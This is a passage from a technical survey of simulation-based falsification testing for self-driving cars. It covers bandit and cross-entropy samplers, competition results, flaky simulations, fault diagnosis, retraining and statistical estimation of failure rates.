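The search is also finding proportionally fewer dry-road collisions. They made up one in eight collisions at the start, but only one in 83 after the third update. Dry-road collisions are never severe in this example because the car overshoots by less than 0.3 m, so by the third round the elite contains only wet-road crashes.

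### The multi-armed bandit sampler

Viswanadha and colleagues added a sampler in 2021 to counteract this narrowing. A *multi-armed bandit* is a row of slot machines with unknown payouts, where a player has to divide a limited number of plays between machines that have paid well and machines that are still largely untried. Here each bucket is a machine, and a counterexample is a payout. For every bucket j the sampler computes

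Q = μ + √((2 / T) · ln t),

where μ is the proportion of the bucket's runs that produced a counterexample, T is the number of runs in the bucket, and t is the total number of runs. The square root is a bonus for buckets with few runs.

Suppose there have been 100 runs. Bucket A has had 40 runs and 10 counterexamples, so its Q is 0.25 + 0.48 = 0.73. Bucket B has had 5 runs and no counterexamples, so its Q is 0 + 1.36 = 1.36. Bucket C has had 40 runs and no counterexamples, so its Q is 0 + 0.48 = 0.48. The sampler tries B next because five runs are too few to rule it out.

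According to the paper's text, the algorithm picks the bucket that *minimizes* Q, but in the step-by-step listing it picks the maximum. Only the maximum makes sense, since bucket C has the lowest Q here, and the sampler has already explored it thoroughly without finding a failure. The listing also writes μ as a count of counterexamples, although in the text μ is a proportion. With raw counts, the μ of the first bucket to accumulate a few failures would soon outweigh any bonus.

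The sampler can also handle several requirements ranked in a rulebook. It records which requirements each run violates, keeps only the worst combinations so far under the ranking, and counts how often each bucket has produced them. If the worst run so far came too close to vehicle 1 and a new run comes too close to vehicles 1 and 2, the sampler discards the old combination and its counts. From then on, it rewards a bucket only for runs that produce the new combination.

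### Parallel search and ranked requirements in CARLA

A single CARLA run can take a minute or more, so Viswanadha and colleagues also made VerifAI run several simulators at once. They tested this on seven scenarios based on a US government list of typical pre-crash situations. Each search lasted 30 minutes, and each run covered at most about 30 seconds of simulated time. The requirement was that vehicle centres stay at least 5 m apart.

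With five simulators in parallel, VerifAI completed 2.7 to 5.0 times as many runs as with one, and 3.9 times as many on average. Some of the variation came from rules in the scenario programs that end a run early. The extra runs also made estimates of the failure probability more precise, with confidence intervals 0.44 to 0.61 times as wide. This is only the usual gain from a larger sample, since four times as many runs halve the width of the interval wherever they fall in the search space. Viswanadha and colleagues nevertheless describe it as double the coverage of that space.

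The bandit sampler found more counterexamples than Halton and slightly fewer than cross-entropy. Plots of the sampled points show that its test cases were more varied than cross-entropy's, though the paper reports no measure of variety.

In another experiment, the ego vehicle and five other cars drove towards a four-way intersection and then went straight or turned. Each of the five requirements concerned the ego vehicle's distance to one of the other cars, and the aim was to violate as many as possible in a single run.

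| Ranking of the five requirements | One simulator | Five simulators |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 4 |
| Partial | 4 | 5 |
| Complete | 4 | 5 |

Ranking probably helped because it lets the sampler compare more pairs of runs. Without a ranking, "too close to cars 1 and 2" and "too close to cars 3 and 4" count as equally good, and the sampler keeps rewarding both. But the paper gives only one outcome for each setting, so a difference of one requirement may be due to chance.

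The difference from the ordinary method is larger. When Viswanadha and colleagues combined the five requirements into a single formula that is violated only when a run violates all five, the cross-entropy sampler found no counterexample. The robustness of such a formula is the largest of the five margins, so a run that comes dangerously close to four cars but stays 30 m from the fifth scores the same as a run that stays 30 m from all five.

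### Where the search fails

That combined formula is a case of flat robustness, where very different runs get the same score. The simplest cause is a monitor that returns only true or false, like the one in VerifAI's introductory example. A near miss then gets the same score as a drive along an empty road, so the scores can't guide an active sampler until it finds its first violation by chance. Signals with only a few possible values have a similar effect. Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues found that a requirement on a car's gear changes gives scores stuck at levels such as 0.5. Testers can sometimes make the scores vary again by adding a term, as *ScenicRules* does for cars that have already left the road completely.

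Rare failures are hard to find even when the robustness isn't flat. In the test problem with a speed limit of 120 for the first 20 seconds, the car reaches only 120.2 even with full throttle throughout. Random sampling hardly ever keeps the throttle near its maximum the whole time. In the 2026 edition of ARCH-COMP, an annual competition for verification tools, ten random searches of 1,500 simulations each found no violation.

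An active sampler can at least follow the rising speed towards that failure, but it has no such trend to follow towards an isolated one. Suppose a neural network misses the traffic cones only when each of the three components of the car's colour lies in a particular 5% of its range. Then one test case in 8,000 fails. At 30 seconds per run, random sampling would need 67 hours on average to find a failure, and an active sampler would do no better, because scores near the failure are no different from scores elsewhere.

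After an active sampler finds one failure, it may return many more counterexamples that reveal the same fault, like the wet-road crashes that crowded out the dry-road ones above. Dreossi and colleagues recommend passive samplers for finding varied failures and active ones for quickly generating similar counterexamples. The tester can also run the search again with the known failure excluded, for example by fixing the road as dry in the braking example.

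VerifAI's cross-entropy and bandit samplers also have trouble with failures that depend on a relation between two features, because they keep separate probabilities for each feature. Suppose two cars each reach a crossing at a random time between 0 and 10 seconds, and they collide if they arrive within half a second of each other. About 10% of test cases then end in a collision. With five 2-second buckets per car, 18% of each car's arrival times in the elite fifth of the runs fall in each end bucket and 21% in each of the middle three. The sampler started with 20% in each bucket, so it has learned almost nothing, even though the rule is simple. If it eventually settles by chance on one arrival time for both cars, it will again produce copies of a single case.

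Viswanadha and colleagues suggest that future work analyse how features vary together. Bayesian optimization already models all the features jointly. The tester can also rewrite the scenario program to sample one car's arrival time and the other car's delay relative to it. The failure then depends only on the delay, so a sampler with separate buckets for each feature can easily learn which delays cause it.

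### Search methods outside VerifAI

*Evolutionary search* keeps a population of test cases, discards those with the highest robustness, and makes new ones by altering or combining the rest. SLaFE, which found violations of all ten traffic rules in the comparison with LawBreaker, uses a similar approach. CMA-ES, a variant of evolutionary search, draws test cases from a bell-shaped distribution and learns which features should change together, so it can represent the "same time" relation. The falsification tool ForeSee combines CMA-ES with a tree search that chooses which part of the formula to try to violate, so it doesn't need to compare margins in different units.

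Some tools learn a fast approximation of the simulator and search that instead. ARIsTEO, for example, looks for a violation in the approximation and then checks it in the real simulator. If the violation doesn't occur there, the tool uses the result to improve the approximation. ARIsTEO is designed for models that take hours to simulate once.

*Adaptive stress testing*, which researchers first applied to an aircraft collision-avoidance system in 2015, chooses a small disturbance at each time step of the run, such as a change in a pedestrian's speed or an error in a sensor reading. A learning algorithm receives a reward for causing a failure and a penalty for choosing unlikely disturbances. The goal is to find the most likely failure, for example one caused by a pedestrian who speeds up a little at a bad moment rather than one who sprints at the car. The tester has to supply the probability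 model that determines how likely each disturbance is. CRLFal, a newer reinforcement-learning tool, also chooses its inputs step by step, but its reward depends on how much the latest behaviour contributed to a violation.

A search can also produce unrealistic traffic. Learned traffic generators address this weakness. Developers train these models on recorded driving and then steer them towards dangerous situations. Many are *diffusion models*, which start from random noise and refine it into realistic paths for all vehicles. Developers usually steer them with a weighted sum of goals and have to find new weights for each type of scenario.

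Zeng and colleagues replace the weights with temporal-logic formulas that a language model drafts. In November 2026 they reported a further problem with generators that control both the attacking car and the ego vehicle. In one example, the attacker should cut in front of the ego vehicle on a motorway. If the generator applies the safety goals to both vehicles, the attacker moves out of the way instead of cutting in. If it adjusts the attacker while the ego vehicle is already responding, the attacker chases the ego vehicle and then brakes to a standstill. They therefore compute the attack first, against an ego vehicle that has not reacted yet, then fix the attacker's path and look for a response that keeps the ego vehicle safe. A monitor accepts the scenario only if both the attack and the response satisfy the formula, so the ego vehicle has a safe response in every accepted scenario.

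When validity was judged independently of the formulas, the method's share of valid scenarios was 14 percentage points higher than with weights tuned separately for each scenario type. From written descriptions, the method produced at least one valid scenario for 11 of the 16 pre-crash situation types that the public data could express. Learned planners failed more often in these scenarios than in the original ones. The method complements falsification but doesn't replace it, because it searches for situations that are hard in general and doesn't use a particular planner's failures to guide the next attempt.

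### Language models as falsifiers

A language model can also replace the sampler. Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues published such a tool, LLM-Falsifier, in September 2026. Its prompt contains the formula, the names and ranges of the inputs, and the ten most recent test cases, each with its score, some output values, and the moment that determined the robustness. The model proposes one new test case, the simulator runs it, and the result goes into the next prompt.

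Descriptive names help the search a great deal. On the speed-limit problem, GPT-5 nano succeeded in nine of ten searches when it received only numbered inputs and scores, and needed 25.2 simulations on average. Once the prompt included the formula and words such as "throttle" and "brake", it succeeded every time, after 1.4 simulations on average. An open-source model's reasoning shows why. It called for high throttle and low brake, and the model set the throttle to 100 and the brake to 0. The output values and the decisive moment helped with harder requirements. For the requirement that a car whose engine stays below 3,000 revolutions per minute must also stay below a speed of 35 for the first four seconds, they reduced the average from 33.9 simulations to 9.7.

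With GPT-5 mini, LLM-Falsifier matched or beat the best tool from the 2025 competition on 14 of 21 requirements. On six of them, it found a violation with its first simulation in every search. It found no violations for four requirements, including two about gear changes, but it had only 100 simulations per search while the competitors had 1,500.

GPT-5 mini took about 82 seconds to make each proposal on the car model, which would more than double the time per test for a one-minute CARLA run. The approach is most useful when simulations are slow or when a good guess avoids many of them. The models in these experiments date from 2025, and much stronger ones are now available. However, the benchmarks are well suited to this approach because pressing the accelerator is an obvious way to break a speed limit, whereas nobody would have guessed from common sense that an orange car hides traffic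 cones.

### Results from the 2026 competition

Khandait, Arcaini and colleagues (2026), in *ARCH-COMP 2026 Category Report*, compare eight falsification tools with random sampling. Each tool searched for a violation of a requirement ten times, running up to 1,500 simulations each time. The table covers inputs that change only in steps at fixed times, and gives the average number of simulations in successful attempts. If fewer than ten attempts succeeded, a fraction shows how many did.

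| Requirement | Random | CRLFal (reinforcement learning) | ForeSee (CMA-ES and tree search) | PSY-TaLiRo (Bayesian) | GLLMPro (language model) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed stays below 120 for 20 s | 0/10 | 30.7 | 472.6 (8/10) | 1,131.7 (5/10) | 1 |
| If the engine turns slowly, speed stays below 50 for 8 s | 472.2 | 53.3 | 252.4 | 782.2 (6/10) | 316.7 (9/10) |
| Car stays in fourth gear for 2.5 s after changing into it | 47.9 | 23.3 | 40.4 | 37.4 | 161 |
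| A rule about spacing in a line of five cars | 37.4 | 4.5 | 52.2 | 32.2 | 250.9 (7/10) |

GLLMPro, which uses GPT-5, found a violation of the speed limit on its first attempt every time but did worse than random sampling on the gear and spacing requirements. CRLFal did well on all four. PSY-TaLiRo was at a disadvantage because it shared its 1,500 simulations among all the requirements for a given model. Khandait and colleagues declare no winner, partly because several tools need tuning for each problem and not every team attempted every requirement.

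The choice of inputs can matter more than the choice of algorithm. In another part of the competition, where inputs could take other forms, such as smooth curves between fixed points, random sampling violated the fourth-gear requirement in only three of ten attempts. Those three took 932 simulations on average instead of 48. For a similar requirement about first gear, random sampling succeeded once, after 923 simulations, whereas with stepped inputs it succeeded in all ten attempts, after an average of 20.5. Testers make the same kind of choice when they decide which features of a driving scenario may vary, and how.

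These benchmarks are much simpler than a self-driving car. They include a gearbox, a pacemaker and a line of cars that follow one another, and none involves a camera or a city street. They are useful because many tools have attempted the same problems, which occasionally exposes a failure that a whole group of tools has missed. In 2026, no participating tool found a violation of a requirement on the pressure in a steam condenser. The year before, a tool called FReaK, which didn't take part in 2026, had found one in all ten attempts, after 45 simulations on average.

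## From a simulated failure to a fault in the vehicle

A counterexample proves only that one simulated run violated one formula. Before engineers change the driving software, they need to find out whether the failure happens again, whether any driver could have avoided it, whether the formula or the simulator is wrong, and which component failed.

### Running the same test case again

Repeated runs of the same test case should produce the same trace but often don't. Simulators carry out many calculations in parallel, and the order in which they finish can vary from run to run. This causes small differences in position, which grow until one run ends in a crash and another does not. Testers call such test cases *flaky*.

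*Evaluating the Impact of Flaky Simulators on Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (Amini, Naseri and Nejati, 2023) ran random test cases ten times each in five combinations of simulator and driving software. For the worst-affected requirement, the verdict changed between runs in 6% of test cases with the modular driving system Pylot in the CARLA simulator, 40% with the end-to-end system Transfuser in CARLA, and 74% with the built-in driver of the BeamNG simulator. In a simple lane-keeping test on an empty road, the verdict changed in 1% of cases.

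In *Simulation Nondeterminism and Its Impact on Flaky Tests for Autonomous Driving Systems*, Osikowicz, McMinn and Shin tested TransFuser++, a newer end-to-end system, and found 96 of 220 CARLA scenarios flaky. In MetaDrive, a simpler simulator with a small neural network as the driver, only 3 of 1,000 scenarios were flaky. Their definition of flaky is broader because it includes cases where every run fails but the number of violations changes. In 217 of the CARLA scenarios, two runs differed within the first three sensor observations, so most of the variation starts when the simulator sets up the scene.

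Some testers throw flaky cases away, as *Machine Learning-based Test Selection for Simulation-based Testing of Self-driving Cars Software* (2022) did with the 1% to 5% it found. This can discard real failures. When Amini and colleagues watched videos of 40 flaky test cases, only one showed something physically impossible, with the streets disappearing from under the car. The others showed unstable control or ordinary variations, such as a car that hit another vehicle in some runs and missed it in others.

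Huai, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *DeFT*, describe a case in which Apollo turned left from a lane for through traffic and hit a car waiting at the light. It did this in 4 of 20 runs and stopped behind the car in the other 16. They also reran 658 simulated Apollo collisions nine times each. Each rerun reproduced 86% to 91% of the collisions, and 72% recurred in all nine.

If a test case fails in a fifth of its runs, a tester needs 14 reruns to have a 95% chance of seeing the failure again. Ten passes in a row after a repair are fairly weak evidence that the repair worked, because the unrepaired software would pass all ten 11% of the time.

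Simplifying the test case can make a failure easier to reproduce. *Delta debugging* repeatedly deletes part of a failing input and keeps the deletion if the failure remains. *Delta Debugging for Cyber-Physical Systems with Flaky Test Executions* (Valle, Ali and Arrieta, 2026) adapts the method to systems where the same test can pass on one run and fail on another, by repeating runs and comparing the failures statistically. In trials on a lift-dispatching system, a mobile robot and a robot arm, the shortened inputs often reproduced the failure more reliably than the originals. In a driving test, the method could remove parked cars and distant traffic a few at a time.

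### Avoidable and unavoidable collisions

A collision that recurs every time the test is repeated may still be one that no driver could have prevented. Testers can check this with a *reference-driver model*, a simplified driver with a fixed reaction time and braking strength. If the model avoids the collision in the same situation, the collision counts as avoidable. UN Regulation No. 157, on automated lane keeping, describes such a driver for situations where another car cuts in. This driver takes 0.4 s to recognise the danger and another 0.75 s to start braking.

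The table compares several drivers in the braking example, in which a pedestrian steps out 16 to 46 m ahead of a car travelling at 12 m/s. All the drivers have the same brakes.

| Driver | Stopping distance, dry | Stopping distance, wet | Share of the tested car's collisions avoided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car as tested (12 m/s, reacts in 0.5 s) | 16.3 m | 24.0 m | – |
| Instant reaction at 12 m/s | 10.3 m | 18.0 m | 78% |
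| UN driver's reaction time (1.15 s) at 12 m/s | 24.1 m | 31.8 m | 0% |
| Reaction in 0.5 s at 9.4 m/s | 11.0 m | 15.7 m | 100% |

On a wet road, even a driver who reacts instantly cannot stop a car from 12 m/s in time if the pedestrian is less than 18 m away. In the example, only these collisions cannot be avoided by braking once the pedestrian has stepped out. But a car travelling at 9.4 m/s (34 km/h) would avoid them, so the result depends on whether the reference driver takes over when the pedestrian appears or early enough to choose a lower speed. The unavoidable region would shrink further if the reference driver could also swerve.

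Comparing the car with a human reference driver can also hide a fault. Suppose a software change doubles the tested car's reaction time to 1 s. On a wet road, the car would then hit pedestrians up to 30 m away instead of 24 m, but the reference driver with the 1.15 s reaction time would hit them too, so every additional collision would count as unavoidable.

*Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (RSS), which Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua of the company Mobileye proposed in 2017, takes a different approach. It defines what each road user must do and assigns responsibility to whoever fails to do it. For a car following another, the minimum safe distance is

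d = v·t + ½·c·t² + (v + c·t)² / (2a) − v₁² / (2a₁),

or zero if the result is negative. Here v is the following car's speed, t its reaction time, and v₁ the speed of the car ahead. The formula assumes the worst: the following car accelerates at rate c until it reacts and then brakes only at the minimum required rate a, while the car ahead brakes at its maximum rate a₁. With both cars at 12 m/s, a reaction time of 0.5 s, c = 3 m/s², a = 7 m/s² and a₁ = 8 m/s², the distance is 10.4 m. The earlier formula for German law gave 7.3 m because it leaves out the acceleration.

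If the gap falls below d, the following car has the reaction time to respond and must then brake at a rate of at least a. Suppose another car cuts in much closer than d, and the ego vehicle brakes as required but still hits it. Under RSS, the car that cut in is responsible, and a tester can set the counterexample aside. RSS also requires caution where the view is blocked. A car that passes a parked van too fast to stop for someone walking out from behind it has broken a rule even before the pedestrian is visible. As with the reference driver, someone has to choose the numbers, including how fast a hidden pedestrian might be moving.

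### Faults in the formula or the simulator

To check the formula, a tester can replay the run and look at the moment and the term that determined the run's robustness. If two cars are driving normally side by side at that moment, the failure probably comes from a rule that requires their centres to stay 5 m apart. The tester can correct the rule and apply it to the stored traces without running the simulator again.

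The simulator is harder to rule out as the cause of a failure. Lambertenghi and colleagues distinguish *false alarms*, which are simulated failures that do not occur in reality, from *false confidence*, which arises when a simulator misses real failures. A false alarm can come from something as simple as a fault in collision detection. CARLA 0.9.15 has a known fault of this kind, according to Osikowicz and colleagues, so a tester should check whether the vehicles' outlines overlapped when the simulator registered a crash.

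Another check is to run the test case in a second simulator. *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (2025) builds this into the search, which favours test cases that fail with similar scores in both. If a failure occurs in both simulators, a quirk of one is less likely to be the cause. However, both may overestimate tyre grip, and a failure that appears in only one may be real if that simulator models the relevant sensor better.

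### Finding the component

If the failure still occurs after these checks, engineers can look for the faulty component by replacing one component's output with correct values. Dreossi and colleagues attribute the crash into the orange car to the neural network that missed the traffic cones. But their search also varied the vehicle's speed and reaction time, and either could delay a lane change. If the vehicle changed lanes in time when the controller was given the true distance to the cones, the crash depended on the network's error.

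Even with that result, the rest of the software could still be flawed. A better controller might have avoided the crash despite the missed cone by slowing down when it received no reliable distance.

For a planner, engineers can instead replay the original inputs. Huai and colleagues found that Apollo's planner always produces the same plan from the same inputs, but the timing of messages from other components varies between runs. Their tool records the messages during a simulation, identifies which ones the planner had received at each step, and feeds them to the planner alone. This reproduced the faulty plan every time for all 658 collisions. It also cut the average time to reproduce a failure by 44% to 78%, depending on the method that generated the tests.

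### Error tables and single-feature tests

The next step is to find out, starting from VerifAI's error table, which features of the scene cause the component to fail. In *Counterexample-Guided Data Augmentation*, Dreossi, Ghosh and colleagues (2018) analysed 500 images in which the car detector SqueezeDet had made mistakes. For features without a natural order, such as car model and background, they counted which combinations occurred most often. One combination, a forest road with a white car seen from behind and the other cars facing the camera, appeared 13 times. They concluded that the detector misses white cars driving away on forest roads.

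Such a count means little without knowing the combination's share of all the generated images. If that share was also 2.6%, the combination was no harder than average. Likewise, the colour limits in the documentation's traffic-cone example would fill the error table with orange cars, whatever caused the errors.

For numerical features, the same study used *principal component analysis*, which finds the direction in which the data points are most spread out. This gives each feature a number, which is large if the counterexamples vary a lot in that feature. The horizontal position of the first car scored 0.74, brightness 0.45 and contrast 0.44. The paper first explains that *small* values mark the features to which the detector is sensitive, but then concludes that the detector is sensitive to these three because their values are *large*.

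The braking example shows why the first interpretation is usually better. Suppose the error table also records the brightness of the pedestrian's clothes, which has no effect on this car. Collisions happen at every brightness, but only when the gap is between 16 and 24 m. If both features are scaled so that their full ranges run from 0 to 1, the collisions are spread almost four times as widely in brightness as in the gap, so the irrelevant feature gets the largest value.

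*Clustering* groups counterexamples with similar feature values. Each group may have its own cause, as with the wet-road and dry-road collisions in the braking example. But a single fault can produce several groups, and the groups depend on how the tester scales the features.

All these methods find patterns, but establishing the cause still requires a controlled test. For the orange car, a tester would keep the positions, speed and reaction time from the counterexample and change only the colour. If the crash disappears with a blue car and returns with an orange one, colour matters. Repeating the test in other positions would show how general the effect is.

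Fremont and colleagues looked for the cause of a failure in which SqueezeDet reported three cars in an image of one. They wrote Scenic programs that each varied some features of the image and fixed the rest, and generated 150 images from each program. When only the background changed, precision (the share of detections that were correct) stayed low at 50.5%, so the background was not the main problem. Precision rose to 80.3% when only the car's model and colour changed. Further tests suggested that the viewing angle and the car's distance from the camera also mattered, and that the car's model made little difference when the car was close. Some of the differences in these further tests were only about six percentage points, which is small for sets of this size.

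### Two repairs

In another experiment with SqueezeDet, the same researchers tried to improve its detection of cars that partly hide one another. They started with 5,000 images from an existing collection, recorded as the computer drove in *Grand Theft Auto V*. They replaced a random 5% of these with Scenic images of overlapping cars, which kept the training set the same size so that extra data could not explain any improvement. They trained the network eight times on each kind of set, with different random selections of the original images.

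| Training set | Precision, overlapping cars | Recall, overlapping cars | Precision, original test images | Recall, original test images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original images only | 62.8% | 65.7% | 72.9% | 37.1% |
| 5% replaced | 68.9% | 67.3% | 73.1% | 37.0% |

Recall is the share of real cars that the network found. Performance improved on the hard cases and did not drop on the original ones, although precision on overlapping cars varied by several points between training runs.

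The second repair involved a complete control loop instead of still images. In *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System*, Fremont, Chiu and colleagues (2020) tested an experimental Boeing system that steers an aircraft along a runway. A neural network estimates the aircraft's position and direction from a camera on the wing, and a conventional controller steers the aircraft. The specification required the aircraft to come within 1.5 m of the centreline in 10 seconds and stay there. The researchers ruled out unavoidable failures by using only starting positions from which the aircraft could meet this requirement.

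The Berkeley researchers did not know which images Boeing had used for training. The aircraft met the requirement in only 55% of about 4,000 random simulations and left the runway in 9%. Plots of robustness against each feature showed poor performance in the early morning, at a runway intersection, and on clear afternoons.

The last of these was puzzling because the light was good. The researchers noticed that the aircraft's shadow moved across the camera image after noon. They ran simulations with a clear sky and a fixed starting position, varying only the time of day. When they repeated the simulations with shadows switched off, the afternoon fluctuations disappeared. When they replaced the network's estimates with the true position and direction, every case that had failed met the requirement, so all the failures depended on the network's errors.

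They then retrained the network on a new set of images of the same size, covering a wide range of positions, times and weather. When the training images were chosen at random, the aircraft met the requirement in 82% of runs and left the runway in 3.9%. When they were spread evenly by a Halton sequence, it met the requirement in 83% and left the runway in 0.6%. The dependence on time and cloud disappeared, but the network still failed at the runway intersection, so the researchers wrote a second program that placed more of the training images near it.

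The first round of retraining used varied images, not just counterexamples, so it probably worked by filling gaps in the original training set. The same Scenic program generated both the new training images and the test runs, so the improvement applies to the conditions in that program. Failures could still occur on other runways.

### Whether retraining removes the cause

Retraining a network on counterexamples can fix the cases that the search found without fixing the underlying weakness. In 2018, Dreossi and colleagues tested this over several rounds. In each round, they collected images that the detector got wrong, added half to its training set and kept the other half for testing. After the first round, precision on the unused half rose from 70% to 82%, so what the detector had learned carried over to similar images.

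But the search kept finding new counterexamples, although they became rarer. The detector's low scores on these prove little, because the search selects images the detector gets wrong. The time needed to find them is more informative. It rose from about 6 hours in the first round to 14 in the second and 26 in the third, and the researchers stopped the fourth round after more than 50 hours.

The second round also undid some of the earlier gains. It produced four detectors, trained with different numbers of counterexamples, and three of them did worse on the first-round counterexamples than the best first-round detector. Engineers therefore need to keep old counterexamples as tests and rerun them after every change.

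The new training images also need to cover the problem broadly enough. After diagnosing the image in which the detector reported three cars, Fremont and colleagues tried three replacements for a tenth of its training set. The detector's precision on general test images was originally 82.9%. It fell to 78.7% with cropped, flipped and blurred copies of the failing image. Varied images of cars close to the camera raised precision to 87.4%, although recall fell by about a point. Images of close cars at a shallow angle, a narrower category, raised precision only to 84.0%.

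Repairs to a planner need the same care. In the replay tests that Huai and colleagues developed in 2026, a fault counts as reproduced if the planner produces nearly the same faulty plan from the recorded inputs. A revised planner that no longer does so has changed its response to those inputs, but it may still fail when the other car is a metre further away. A stronger test would draw new cases from the original scenario program and search for failures again.

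In the orange car example, engineers could retrain the network on images of cones in front of orange cars and then test it on new images of the same kind. If the cause of the misses is poor contrast between the cones and their background, the network could pass that test and still miss cones in front of an orange lorry or a brick wall. The new search should therefore include backgrounds absent from the retraining images.

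## Estimating failure rates from sampled simulations

After a repair, engineers often want to know how frequently the vehicle still fails. Sampled simulations can estimate this rate if four assumptions hold: the test cases are independent draws, they come from one fixed distribution, the monitor judges every run correctly, and the simulated vehicle fails when the real one would. If one of the first three does not hold, a tester can often calculate how far off the estimate is. A simulator that is milder than the real world produces what Lambertenghi and colleagues call false confidence, which neither such a calculation nor a larger sample can correct.

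### Bounds from independent draws

If each test case fails with probability p, the chance that n independent draws contain no failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. For 1,000 draws and p = 0.3%, this is about 5%. A tester who sees 1,000 clean runs can therefore say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 0.3%. For n clean runs, the bound is 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which is close to 3/n. The 95% confidence means that if the true rate were 0.3% or more, the method would produce a clean result at most about one time in twenty. It is not the probability that this particular car's failure rate is below the bound.

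When some runs fail, the exact binomial interval, also called the Clopper–Pearson interval, gives a lower limit L and an upper limit U. For k failures in n runs, they solve

Σ (i = k to n) C(n, i) · Lⁱ · (1 − L)ⁿ⁻ⁱ = 0.025

Σ (i = 0 to k) C(n, i) · Uⁱ · (1 − U)ⁿ⁻ⁱ = 0.025

where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i runs out of n. In words, L is the rate at which k or more failures would be a 2.5% fluke, and U is the rate at which k or fewer would be. If k is 0, L is 0.

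| Failures in 1,000 runs | Observed rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0 to 0.37% |
| 1 | 0.1% | 0.003% to 0.56% |
| 5 | 0.5% | 0.16% to 1.16% |
| 10 | 1.0% | 0.48% to 1.83% |
| 61 | 6.1% | 4.7% to 7.8% |

The first row has 0.37% instead of 0.3% because the two-sided interval allows only a 2.5% chance of error at the upper end.

These formulas assume that the tester chose n in advance. Falsification tools often stop at the first counterexample, and reporting "one failure in N runs" as a rate then overestimates the failure rate on average. In the braking example, where 6.1% of test cases end in a collision, 1/N would average 18%, because searches that happen to find a collision early produce very high values.

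Repeated runs can also make a sample look larger than it is. Suppose a tester draws 100 test cases and runs each ten times in a deterministic simulator. The 1,000 clean runs contain only 100 independent draws, so the bound is 3%, not 0.3%. If results vary between runs, the repeats add some information about how reliably each case passes, but none about the cases the tester did not draw.

Halton samples are not independent either, since each point falls in a gap left by earlier ones. Viswanadha and colleagues computed 95% intervals for their Halton runs but not for the active samplers, reasoning that Halton sampling approximates random sampling. The resulting intervals are usually conservative, because evenly spread points tend to estimate a rate more accurately than random ones. This is not guaranteed, particularly with many features, where the first few dozen points can line up. A tester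 who wants a proper interval can shift the whole sequence by a random amount, wrapping values round at the ends of their ranges, and repeat this with, say, ten shifts. The ten estimates are independent, so their spread shows the error.

### Wrong verdicts

Suppose the monitor misses a fraction m of real failures and raises a false alarm in a fraction f of safe runs. The rate it reports is then

r = p · (1 − m) + (1 − p) · f.

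If the false-alarm rate f is 0.5%, a car that never fails will show about five failures in 1,000 runs, and the interval in the table, 0.16% to 1.16%, wrongly excludes zero. If the miss rate m is 20% and there are no false alarms, 1,000 runs with no detected failures bound the true failure rate p below 0.37% instead of 0.3%.

False alarms are easier to correct than missed failures, because someone can watch a replay of every counterexample, but nobody watches thousands of runs that passed. To estimate m, a tester has to review a random sample of the passing runs. If failures are rare, that sample may need to be very large to include even one that the monitor missed.

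The estimate also depends on what counts as a failure. Collisions occur in 6.1% of the braking test cases, but 12.8% violate a rule that requires 2 m of clearance. The way repeated runs are counted matters too. In *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran every case in one of their tests three times and counted it as failed if any run ended in a collision. That is sensible for a pass-or-fail test of competence, but it would overestimate how often the car crashes, because a case that ends in a collision in a fifth of its runs would count as a failure 49% of the time.

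### One car, two failure rates

If a tester lowers the pedestrian program's probability of a wet road from 0.2 to 0.02, the collision rate falls from 6.1% to 1.5%, although the car is the same. The rate depends on both the program and the car, so it can't be used to predict the collision rate in a city unless the program's test distribution matches the exposure distribution there.

It is more useful to report the two conditions separately. The car hits the pedestrian in 26.7% of wet test cases and 0.95% of dry ones, so for any share w of wet roads the rate is

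0.0095 + 0.257 · w.

A reader can insert the figure for Seattle or Phoenix. Both conditional rates still depend on the program's range of gaps.

The vehicle itself can change the distribution of traffic behavior. *Learning naturalistic driving environment with statistical realism*, which describes simulated traffic built to match real crash statistics, notes that people might drive differently around an autonomous vehicle. If they cut in more often because they expect it to yield, recordings of ordinary traffic will understate how many cut-ins it has to handle.

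The software has to stay fixed as well. Suppose a company tests ten successive versions, each with a true failure rate of 0.3%, and publishes the first result with 1,000 clean runs. Each version has a 5% chance of such a result, so the chance that at least one of the ten does is 40%. The published bound would look the same if the company had tested a single version once.

### Correcting for a biased search

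An active sampler breaks both the independence premise and the fixed-distribution premise on purpose. In the earlier cross-entropy example, three updates raised the share of runs that ended in a collision from 6% to 70%, with no change to the car. *Importance sampling* recovers the original rate by weighting each run. If p(x) is the probability of test case x in the original program and q(x) its probability under the sampler, the weight is

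w(x) = p(x) / q(x),

and the estimated failure rate is the sum of the weights of all failed runs divided by the total number of runs.

Suppose the tester draws wet and dry roads equally often. The raw collision rate is then (26.7% + 0.95%) / 2 = 13.8%. Wet runs are 2.5 times as common as they should be, so each gets a weight of 0.2 / 0.5 = 0.4, and each dry run gets 0.8 / 0.5 = 1.6. The weighted estimate is

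0.5 × 0.4 × 26.7% + 0.5 × 1.6 × 0.95% = **6.1%**.

Besides removing the bias, this is more efficient. Drawing wet and dry roads equally gives the same precision as the original program with about half as many runs, because a larger share of them contain collisions.

The same correction works for the cross-entropy sampler. After its third update, a wet road with a gap of 16 to 22 m is about 17 times as likely as in the original program, so a collision there gets a weight of 0.06. Collisions on a wet road at 22 to 24 m get a weight of 0.63, and collisions on a dry road get 0.90. The weighted total is again 6.1%, and the sampler reaches a given precision with about a quarter as many runs as the original program.

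The correction works only if the sampler records the probability with which it drew each test case. VerifAI's multi-armed bandit sampler can't supply useful probabilities. At each step it takes the highest-scoring bucket for every feature and chooses randomly only between ties and within the bucket, so most test cases have zero probability at any given step. A cross-entropy sampler has suitable probabilities, but they change as it learns. The simplest approach is to run the search first, then freeze the sampler's distribution and draw a fresh batch from it for the estimate.

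The binomial interval no longer applies once runs are weighted, since one failure may count 15 times as much as another. If no run fails, multiplying the ordinary upper bound by the largest weight still gives a bound on the failure rate. With wet and dry roads drawn equally often, 1,000 runs without a failure would give a bound of 0.3% × 1.6, or just under 0.5%.

### When the weights fail

Weighting can't account for failures that the sampler never draws. If the tester fixes the road as wet, the sample contains no dry-road collisions, and the weighted estimate is 5.3% regardless of the number of runs.

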